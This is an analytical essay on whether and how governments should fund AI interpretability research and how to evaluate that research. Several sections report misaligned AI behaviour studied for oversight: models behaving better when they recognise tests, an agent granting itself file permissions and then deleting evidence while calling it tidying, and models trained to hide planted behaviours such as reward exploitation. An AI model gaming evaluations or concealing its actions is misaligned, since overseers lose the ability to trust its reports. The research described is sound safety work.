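One aim of public support is to help people get mistaken decisions about them corrected. Researchers find a way to identify the factors behind a decision, and a company uses it to write a notice to the applicant. An applicant who recognises a mistake in the notice can complain, and the company can correct the decision. Credit notices serve this aim, as did some of NSF's Fairness in AI grants.

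The weakest step is recognising the mistake. A notice that gives "length of credit history" as a reason doesn't tell the applicant which figure the model used or how it counted. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people because of errors in their files. Its notices name the true cause in 80% of cases, 25% of those applicants recognise the error, 60% of those complain, and the bank corrects 80% of the cases it hears about:

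1,000 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 96 people

With a perfect explanation tool, every notice would include the true cause, and the total would rise to 120. Doubling the share of applicants who recognise the error would instead raise it to 192, and the bank might achieve that without AI research by showing them the data it used. The figures are invented, but they show why better explanation methods alone may help borrowers only a little.

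Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described another benefit in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that companies cannot use opaque AI in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, because the law requires explanations. That slightly overstates the law, since lenders must give accurate reasons but need not use a model that anyone can read. Still, a reliable way to find those reasons would let lenders use more accurate models, which could benefit applicants who are never refused.

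### Making agencies willing to adopt AI

The National Security Commission on AI, an independent body that Congress created, warned in its 2021 final report that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them, according to a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Research could help by showing operators when a system is likely to fail. They would then rely on it at the right times, and their superiors could approve it for more missions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* gives a similar reason for the research that became AI Forge, calling opacity a national security risk in defence and intelligence work.

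This chain is most likely to fail at the step where explanations have to produce well-placed trust. In some experiments on explainable AI, even explanations that contained no information made people trust a system more. An agency could therefore adopt more AI because of its explanations, even though the AI was no more reliable.

The commission's worry about reluctant users also fits 2026 less well than 2021. DARPA's guide to AI Forge starts from the fact that the military is already building AI into its combat systems, some of which act faster than people can supervise. The more pressing danger may now be that agencies use systems whose behavior they cannot predict. If so, successful research would sometimes give an agency reason to stop using a system.

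### Finding faults and security weaknesses

A developer who finds one failure in a model usually wants to know what else will go wrong for the same reason. Interpretability researchers would trace the failure to a mechanism, predict which other inputs trigger it, and repair the mechanism. The developer would then retest the model to check that the repair broke nothing else. The Senate's prize bill, S. 3336, mainly serves this aim, as do parts of AI Forge.

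The Federation of American Scientists describes three possible uses:

- Developers could correct outdated facts inside a model without retraining it, for example after a foreign government falls.
- They could make a model forget secrets that it memorised during training, such as blueprints, which attackers can extract with the right prompts.
- They could block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

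Jailbreaks are the clearest example of what interpretability might add to ordinary testing. Amodei points out that people can currently find them only by trying prompts, and there are far too many to try them all. If researchers knew how a model represents dangerous knowledge and what determines whether it reveals that knowledge, they might be able to block whole categories of jailbreaks at once.

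Repairing a fault in a model is harder than finding it. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that current methods for editing facts and removing knowledge often damage a model's other abilities. Superposition makes it likely that the component causing a fault also serves useful functions, so identifying it may not make a safe repair possible. Even without a repair, users can learn from a diagnosis when to avoid the model.

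### Detecting hidden aims that behavioural tests miss

Developers normally judge a model by how it behaves in tests. A model that can recognise a test could behave well there and badly in real use, so good test results would prove little. Researchers therefore want to look inside the model for signs of concealment. For this to help, they would have to find such a sign, show that altering it changes the model's behaviour, and persuade the developer to retrain the model or delay its release.

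The need for this work has become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. On December 2, 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that AI agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and that one such incident happened during its own tests. The institute also studies monitors, which are usually other AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning and can block harmful steps. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

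A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task and a few days' work, which peralice called tentative, but such a pattern would make behavioural tests misleading.

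Interpretability tools have already helped with this problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of another model, Mythos Preview, that gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the evidence. The model explained the removal as harmless tidying, but a tool that translates activations into words labelled it a "cleanup to avoid detection".

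The weakest step is establishing what such a signal means. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of recent trends in the field, warns that a tool that puts activations into words can report thoughts the model didn't have. Altering the activations can help researchers check, but if the model then behaves worse, they must still rule out that they simply damaged it.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 leave a similar gap. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), reports that the score was high in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without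 that estimate, a regulator can't tell how much to discount the test results.

Federal programmes only partly cover this aim. Senator Schatz's 2025 amendment would have supported research on hidden behaviours, but it had no budget and did not become law. DARPA warns in its AI Forge guide that capable agents can "game" evaluations, but it classes that problem under AI control, not interpretability.

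### Learning science from models

Some models predict the properties of proteins or DNA very well, but biologists often can't use the predictions to understand the biology. Researchers could look inside such a model for the patterns it uses, turn one into a hypothesis and test it in a laboratory. DARPA describes this as a secondary use of the causal methods it wants from AI Forge, and NSF's grant to Stanford has a related purpose.

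Suppose a feature inside a protein model activates on 300 proteins, and biologists already know that 240 of them bind zinc. They could test whether the other 60 also bind it. If most do, the biologists will have discovered new zinc-binding proteins by studying the model.

Translating the feature into a hypothesis is the weak step, because researchers most easily recognise concepts they already know. A feature that doesn't match anything in the textbooks might be a discovery or just a quirk of the training data, and a laboratory can't afford to test thousands of them. But unlike the other aims, this one has the advantage that an experiment on real proteins can confirm the result, even if researchers never settle exactly how the model used the feature.

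### The case for spending more

The first of three recommendations in the Federation of American Scientists' memo is that the White House name interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research, which sets goals for three to five years. This change would cost nothing, but it would not provide any funding by itself. The budget office would then tell agencies to follow the plan, DARPA and NSF would request the money, and Congress would decide whether to appropriate it.

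Second, the memo recommends that agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts know which security failures matter most, so they would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes work, and the interpretability groups would help repair the weaknesses the experts found. AI Forge involves the three agencies the memo names, but it funds universities and doesn't follow this sequence of attack and repair.

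The memo's third recommendation is that agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI, by adding the expected cost of unforeseen failures to the price. For example, an opaque system might cost $10 million and have a 5% chance of an unforeseen failure costing $100 million. Its expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 100 = $15 million. A more interpretable system at $12 million, with a 2% chance of the same failure, would cost 12 + 0.02 × 100 = $14 million and win the contract. This could create a large market for interpretable AI, but nobody can yet estimate these failure probabilities. According to the memo, ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult, but research under the other two recommendations should help.

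The memo and Amodei's essay are both based on the concern that AI capabilities may advance faster than researchers' understanding of them. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding how they work.

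But Amodei did not ask the government for research money. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test their models, and export controls on chips so that democracies could give up some of their lead to work on safety. He also urged more academics to join the field, since much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. His essay is therefore better evidence that the research is urgent than that the federal government should fund it.

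Urgency can even be an argument against federal programmes, because they are slow. In July 2025, the White House recommended the programme that became AI Forge. If its first teams started work in December 2026, they would demonstrate results in December 2027, near the end of the period that worried Amodei.

The usual economic argument for public funding is that companies pass up some research whose total benefits exceed its cost, because they have little reason to count the benefits to anyone else. Suppose a method for testing explanations would cost $5 million to develop, and would be worth $2 million to the company that developed it and $12 million to other developers, lenders and hospitals. No company would pay for it alone, though the total benefit is nearly three times the cost.

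DARPA applies this reasoning to national security problems. It wants AI Forge to reduce the risk of working on them so that companies will later invest their own money. The argument is most convincing for things that many organisations could use but no company could easily sell, such as shared tests, open tools and independent checks of commercial models.

### Whether companies already do this research

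If the method above were worth $6 million to its developer, the company would pay for it anyway, and a grant would mostly save its shareholders money. Amodei gave this argument some support when he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and invited competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team, and the number of people in the field has grown from a handful to hundreds in about five years, according to podcast host Robert Wiblin.

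DARPA replies that it will complement commercial work rather than duplicate it. But it also tells AI companies that the programme will let them draw on the country's best university researchers and gain credibility in national security. It would be reasonable to ask the companies to contribute computing time and access to their models in return.

A better reply is that companies choose what to study and publish about their own products. Outsiders learned that Mythos 5.2 often recognises when it is being tested because Anthropic disclosed it, and they still don't know how this affects its behaviour. A university or government laboratory with suitable access could measure the effect and publish the result even if it embarrassed the company. This supports public spending on independent checks more than on general research into new methods, where companies already have larger models and more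 money.

### Whether mechanistic work repays the money

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that more than a decade of such research had produced almost nothing of lasting value. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. A summary that short has to leave out the rare cases that simple rules don't cover, which are often the dangerous ones. They argued that AI researchers should study larger patterns, as meteorologists do instead of following every molecule in the air.

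Their evidence includes neurons that respond to unrelated things and heat maps that hardly depend on the model. They also cite three other results:

- A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear meaning, but it seemed to mean something else when researchers used different sentences.
- DeepMind researchers needed months to find the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights, and their account worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.
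- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale down mechanistic work but not end it. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks has helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

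Their conclusion about returns looks too harsh by late 2026, because Anthropic now uses interpretability tools in audits of its main models. But the technique that exposed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was close to representation engineering, the approach they favour. Researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not map the model's mechanisms. Representation engineering also fits DARPA's definition of interpretability, so their objection is a reason to fund different interpretability research and only partly a reason to fund less.

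Some leading mechanistic interpretability researchers have come to a similar view. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and he explained the change in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team was disappointed by progress toward that goal, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and later decided that it had learned little from this measure about whether the autoencoders were useful.

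The team now chooses a safety goal and then a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and another tries to discover it. The team starts with the simplest method, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops something more complicated only if that fails. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

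*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a focus on task scores will displace the goal of understanding models. Studying a model's insides takes extra effort, and if funders compare the results with those of easier methods that don't look inside, only projects that beat those methods will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Nanda's team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. For instance, researchers who claim to know why a model deceives its users can test that claim by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the deception.

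The choice between pragmatic projects and slower attempts at understanding matters to federal funders because the two suit different kinds of funding. A pragmatic project has a clear test and can finish within AI Forge's 12 months, but companies also have good reasons to pay for such work. NSF grants may be better for the slower work, which companies are less likely to fund. NSF could still ask those researchers to make predictions that could prove wrong.

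### Whether to use simple models from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that agrees with an opaque model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and one that always agreed could replace the model. Rudin also disputed the idea that opaque models are usually more accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income, age and past convictions, short sets of rules can often do about as well.

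This argument is strong in the case of credit scoring. A lender that can get nearly the same accuracy from a points system doesn't need a research programme to explain a neural network, and its customers can check the result more easily. The argument is much weaker for a language model that writes software or summarises intelligence reports, because nobody knows how to do that work with a short list of rules. Google DeepMind reports some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

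Public funders can support more than one approach. They could ask applicants who want to explain an opaque model to show first that a simple one performs significantly worse on the same task. They can also fund Rudin's alternative, as NSF did with its grant to Duke for readable decision trees in intensive care.

### Whether it speeds up capabilities

Engineers who understand why a model fails can also use that knowledge to build a more powerful one. People who think AI is already advancing too quickly may see this as a drawback of interpretability research. Some supporters present it as a benefit: the Federation of American Scientists hopes that understanding current systems will lead to better designs, and DARPA hopes AI Forge will speed up adoption. The programme's open licences would also make its tools available to developers in other countries.

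Amodei replies that capabilities will advance anyway, so it is better for understanding to advance too. This argument is plausible for a few university projects, whose contribution to capabilities would be tiny compared with the companies' own research. It is less convincing if a public programme produces a major breakthrough.

This worry is also hard to fully reconcile with the complaint about poor returns, because methods that reveal almost nothing about a model are unlikely to make it much more capable. Funders can reduce the risk by favouring work on detecting deception or checking explanations over work on making models more efficient, though some findings will serve both purposes.

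### The six cases compared

The money column gives the kind of sum as well as the amount, because planned, proposed and appropriated money are not comparable.

| Case | Main aim | Instrument | Money | Legal status, early December 2026 | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Explainable AI programme | Better decisions by people who use AI | Research awards | Planned: about $0.8–2 million per team a year | Ended in 2021 | User studies, mostly with and without explanations |
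| Rules for credit and medical software | Contesting refusals; checking medical advice | Duty on lenders; exemption for software developers | None for research | In force | Notices, labels and displays, with no explicit test of faithfulness |
| NIST's mandate and H.R. 9363 | Shared definitions and tests | Voluntary standards | Appropriated: at least $55 million for all NIST AI research in 2026. Proposed: $20 million a year for its AI centre | 2020 Act in force; bill approved only in committee | Definitions so far; tests if NIST develops them |
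| Prize bills | Security (S. 3336); AI research in general (the others) | Prize competitions | Proposed: $10 million over five years in S. 3336, for two subjects | Not enacted; will lapse in January unless passed | Scored results, if the organisers set an objective test |
| NSF grants and NDIF | Fairness, safety and access to large models | Grants and a shared facility | Committed: $6.2 million to NDIF by August 2025, plus smaller grants | Funded under NSF's general authority | Published papers and open tools |
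| AI Forge | Predicting failures and speeding up adoption | 12-month university projects | Announced: $40 million, with no stated source or years | Executive programme; first application round closed, no award named | Demonstrations and open code |

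## How to tell whether funded research helps

Research programmes on explainable AI mostly report papers, code and demonstrations, which show that researchers did some work. An evaluator also needs to know whether the explanations are true, whether they help anyone do a task, and whether the work would have happened without public money. A true explanation may not help an auditor, and a company might have built a useful tool anyway.

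### Why there is seldom a known right answer

To check an explanation of a language model's output directly, researchers would need to know how the model really reached that output, which is what they wanted the explanation to tell them. This is a particular problem for sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to recover the features a model uses, because nobody has a list of the true features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether such "true concepts" exist.

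Two different explanations can also fit the same evidence. Income and postcode are often correlated, so a lender's software may attribute a loan refusal to income when the network used postcodes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this problem, known as identifiability, as critical to understanding why the field makes so many false discoveries.

Researchers test explanation methods indirectly. They try a method on an untrained model, compare it with a much simpler method, or try it on a model they built so that they already know how it works. Failing such a test is good evidence against a method, but passing doesn't prove that its explanations are true.

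### Explanations of models that had learned nothing

The best-known early test examined saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), researchers at Google and Berkeley damaged classifiers in two ways and checked whether the maps changed.

One test replaced the model's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back layer by layer. The other shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model on them. That model memorised more than 95% of its training labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels had no real connection to the pictures. A saliency map that looks the same for this model and a properly trained one can't be explaining what the properly trained one learned about birds or handwritten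 digits.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. They had looked convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

Some results were mixed. With the integrated gradients method, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so anyone judging by eye would have missed how much the map had changed. But when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

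Newer tools have the same weakness. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. A funder could require almost any project to test its methods on a network with random weights, since the test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation.

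### A benchmark for locating mechanisms

By 2025 researchers had enough competing methods to need a common test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides one, with four tasks and five models. Part of it tests circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly perform a task. The benchmark replaces the activations everywhere outside a proposed circuit with those from a different prompt, then measures how much of the original behaviour survives. As with the share recovered in activation patching, a score of 1 means that the circuit alone behaves like the full model, and 0 means that keeping the circuit intact does no better than replacing every activation.

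A large circuit can easily score close to 1, since a circuit containing the whole network would score 1. The benchmark therefore tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures the average distance from 1, so lower is better. The best method was off by 0.11 or less on most tasks and by up to 0.18 on the harder science questions. This is real progress compared with circuits chosen at random, which were off by about 0.7.

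Only one of the five models was built to contain a known circuit, so only its results could be checked against the correct answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81. Exact activation patching of each connection scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss the effect of changing several together.

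The benchmark also tests claims about where a model stores a concept. For instance, a model adding 17 and 25 might store whether to carry the one. If researchers replace that stored value with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The methods did badly on this task, at about chance level for Google's Gemma 2 model. Either they failed to find where the model stores the carry, or the model doesn't add by carrying.

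Across these tasks, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. As expected, a method that learned from examples of the concept did best. Mueller and colleagues keep some of the test data private and score submissions themselves, which makes it harder for a team to tune its method to the answers. Federal programmes could copy this cheaply.

### Autoencoders against simple methods

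*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a more practical test of whether a tool can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model to talk about that concept. It used 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. To measure steering, another AI model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score is low if a response fails on any of the three.

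| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, takes the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. It beat the autoencoders on both tests after seeing only 144 examples per concept.

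The table is weaker evidence against interpretability methods than it appears. Much of the autoencoders' poor detection score came from badly labelled features, since choosing features using labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did about as well without looking inside the model, so the detection test may mostly have measured vocabulary. Asking a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge works well, but it doesn't show how the model represents the bridge.

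Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the steering result. They labelled features using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a suitable steering strength for each feature instead of one for all. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. They had filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result therefore shows how well good features can steer a model, but is weaker evidence about typical features.

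Google DeepMind's team chose a task that matters outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. The team expected autoencoders to do well because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

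Instead, a plain linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, while detectors built on several autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar data but got worse on the new prompts. After this and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. A 2025 conference paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that adding autoencoders to a set of simple detectors did not consistently improve results.

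The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders find true features, since even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better detector. He is right that an accurate tool can still perform worse than a simpler one at a particular job. But an agency that paid for better monitoring would reasonably want to know that a simple probe already provides it. Marks himself argued that when methods outside interpretability perform better at a task, people should conclude that the task needs interpretability less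 than they thought.

### Autoencoders against random numbers

The newest tests use the same idea as the 2018 sanity checks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. All four types of autoencoder they trained explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features other than the ones that produced them.

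They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with deliberately weakened versions. In the most successful weakened version, each feature's direction was random at first and could change only slightly during training.

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Handicapped autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether an AI model can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
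| Detecting concepts from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions that could move only "slightly" could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which left some room to learn. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for rebuilding fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Training does achieve something, but on the usual tests a normal autoencoder scores nearly the same as one that has kept most of its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

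Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the field's standard test suite. The checks included scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random settings and tracking scores during training, when they should improve. Two measures failed badly, and at some settings their scores fell as training continued. On one version of one of these two measures, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

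The other measures were better but still unreliable at detecting small differences. When Chanin compared four very similar designs, only seven of 34 scores reliably told them apart. The most dependable measure used 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version, so more testing is part of the remedy. Researchers often justify a new design by a small gain on one of these scores, so a grant reviewer should ask how much the score changes when the researchers repeat the same test.

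This work gives funders several inexpensive ways to catch a false explanation, though none of it proves that an explanation is true. The most useful checks are a random control, a comparison with a simple competing method, and a repeat run.

### Looking for planted faults

A developer worried about a hidden fault in a model may not care whether a tool has found the model's "true features", as long as it helps people find the fault. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested this with an auditing game, in which they trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and then to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (recounted in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

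The game showed that skilled people can find a model's hidden objective, but not how much interpretability contributed. Marks, who worked on the game, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the objective. That method requires the training data rather than the model's activations, and outside auditors rarely get either from a company. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and no team can play twice, because it knows the answer after the first game.

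AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each audit afresh. Each of the 56 target models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a stronger or a weaker method. The agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

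With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't look inside the target, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text without the usual chat format.

Interpretability tools gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same protection, and lowered success by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger protection. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

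Looking inside the model did help in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only one of 16 ordinary audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features connected with regulation and criticism of government, it noticed the bias in eight. With the best prompting tools, however, it did so in 15.

Another case shows why an explanation's truth and its usefulness need separate tests. A model had learned to cheat at programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The AI agent investigating the model didn't follow up on this good clue and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and it may shrink as agents improve. A person might have understood the clue, so results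 with an AI investigator don't automatically apply to human auditors.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose auditors find a fault in 50% of audits, and the makers of a new tool say it raises this to 70%. An evaluator wants to run at most a 5% risk of seeing an effect when the tool makes no difference, and to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Statisticians call these 5% significance and 80% power. The number of audits needed in each group is

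n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)²

n = (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.04 ≈ 93

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and 0.6 is the average of the two success rates. The evaluator therefore needs about 93 audits with the tool and 93 without it, or 186 in total. Detecting a ten-point improvement, from 50% to 60%, would take about 390 audits in each group. With four teams in each group, the result would be statistically significant only if every team with the tool succeeded and every team without it failed.

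These audits must be independent, and 93 audits of the same model are not. If the first few auditors find its fault easily, the others probably will too. Suppose the evaluator runs 16 audits on each model, and the results for any one model have a correlation of 0.5. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (16 − 1) × 0.5 = 8.5

which means about 790 audits in each group, spread over some 50 models. AuditBench reduced this problem by testing every tool on the same 56 models, so that easy and hard targets were the same for each. It still covers only 14 behaviours, which is a small sample of the things that could be wrong with a model.

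If each human audit takes three people three days, at a hypothetical $1,000 per person per day, 186 audits cost about $1.7 million. That is more than AI Forge allowed for a whole project in its first cycle, so such a project couldn't pay for enough human audits to establish an improvement of this size in its final demonstration. The programme could use AI investigators for most of the testing and people for a smaller check on the best tools. Several projects could also share one set of models with planted faults, which would make their results comparable.

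### Why natural faults may be harder

As with the prize contest described earlier, faults that researchers plant through brief extra training may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small, readable part of the model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Their results varied greatly with the planting method. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group better resembles a model with a natural fault.

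*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify biases planted in models that answered clinical questions. The agent did best on racial bias, then gender, and worst on age. Without interpretability tools, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. An audit of this kind may mostly measure how openly a model discusses its bias. A model that had learned not to mention its bias would be more worrying and harder to catch.

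Scoring can also be unfair, because the model may have had other faults before anyone planted one, and an auditor who reports one of those gets no credit.

Evaluators can avoid planting by testing predictions about natural behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an AI agent an interpretability tool and measures how much better it predicts a target model's behaviour than an agent without the tool. For example, an explanation might attribute a loan refusal to the applicant's debts. The agent predicts what the model would decide if the debts were half as large, and the evaluator halves them in the input and runs the model to check the prediction. DARPA's Explainable AI teams gave people similar prediction tasks between 2017 and 2021.

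This kind of test uses the model's actual behaviour as the answer key, so evaluators don't need to know the model's mechanism or plant anything in it. But they can test only the changes they think of, so they will miss a trigger that nobody suspects. A public programme would do well to use both kinds of test.

### What papers, citations and downloads leave out

Even if a funded project produces a tool that passes these tests, the public money may have made little difference, because the same researchers might have built the tool with a foundation grant. Counts of papers, citations and downloads cover only what happened after an award, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

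Citation counts, popularity and download counts are poor measures of quality. Researchers cite some papers as warnings, and those citations count the same as any others. SAEBench became the standard test for autoencoders while two of its measures were misleading, so its popularity was little evidence of its accuracy. Download counts include automatic installations and people who try a program once.

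The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark shows how hard it can be to credit research to a particular funder. Its authors include David Bau and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, who work on NDIF, NSF's shared facility for large models. Yet the paper's acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy, Google, Apple, an OpenAI grant programme and the European Union, among others, and no US federal agency. NSF's support for NDIF may have helped indirectly, by keeping a group of skilled researchers together. Counting only papers that acknowledge NSF would miss any such contribution, while counting every paper by its grant holders would overstate it.

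Company research complicates the estimate further. The survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profit groups and universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, and one of them moved to Anthropic after doing the work. People take ideas with them when they move between these places. Suppose a university team publishes a method in 2028 that a company would have developed privately in 2029. The public money bought one year of earlier use, plus access for everyone outside the company. That could be worth a lot or very little, but the method would have existed without the funding.

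Results can also take many years. After 12 months, most of the results will come from work that was nearly finished when the award arrived and was therefore least likely to have needed it. After ten years, it will be hard to separate the original project's effects from those of hundreds of other influences.

Research goals change. Many researchers once judged autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations and now judge them by whether they help with a task, so a project from 2023 could have met its original target and still look like a failure today. Funders shouldn't punish teams for dropping a bad target, but a team that chooses its target after seeing the results can always choose one it has met. A dated record of each target and the reason for any change would let an evaluator tell these cases apart.

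### Comparing winners with near misses

The most practical way to estimate how much difference funding makes is to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so a funded proposal that scored 78 is probably much like an unfunded one that scored 77. If the funded applicants later do much better, the award is a likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

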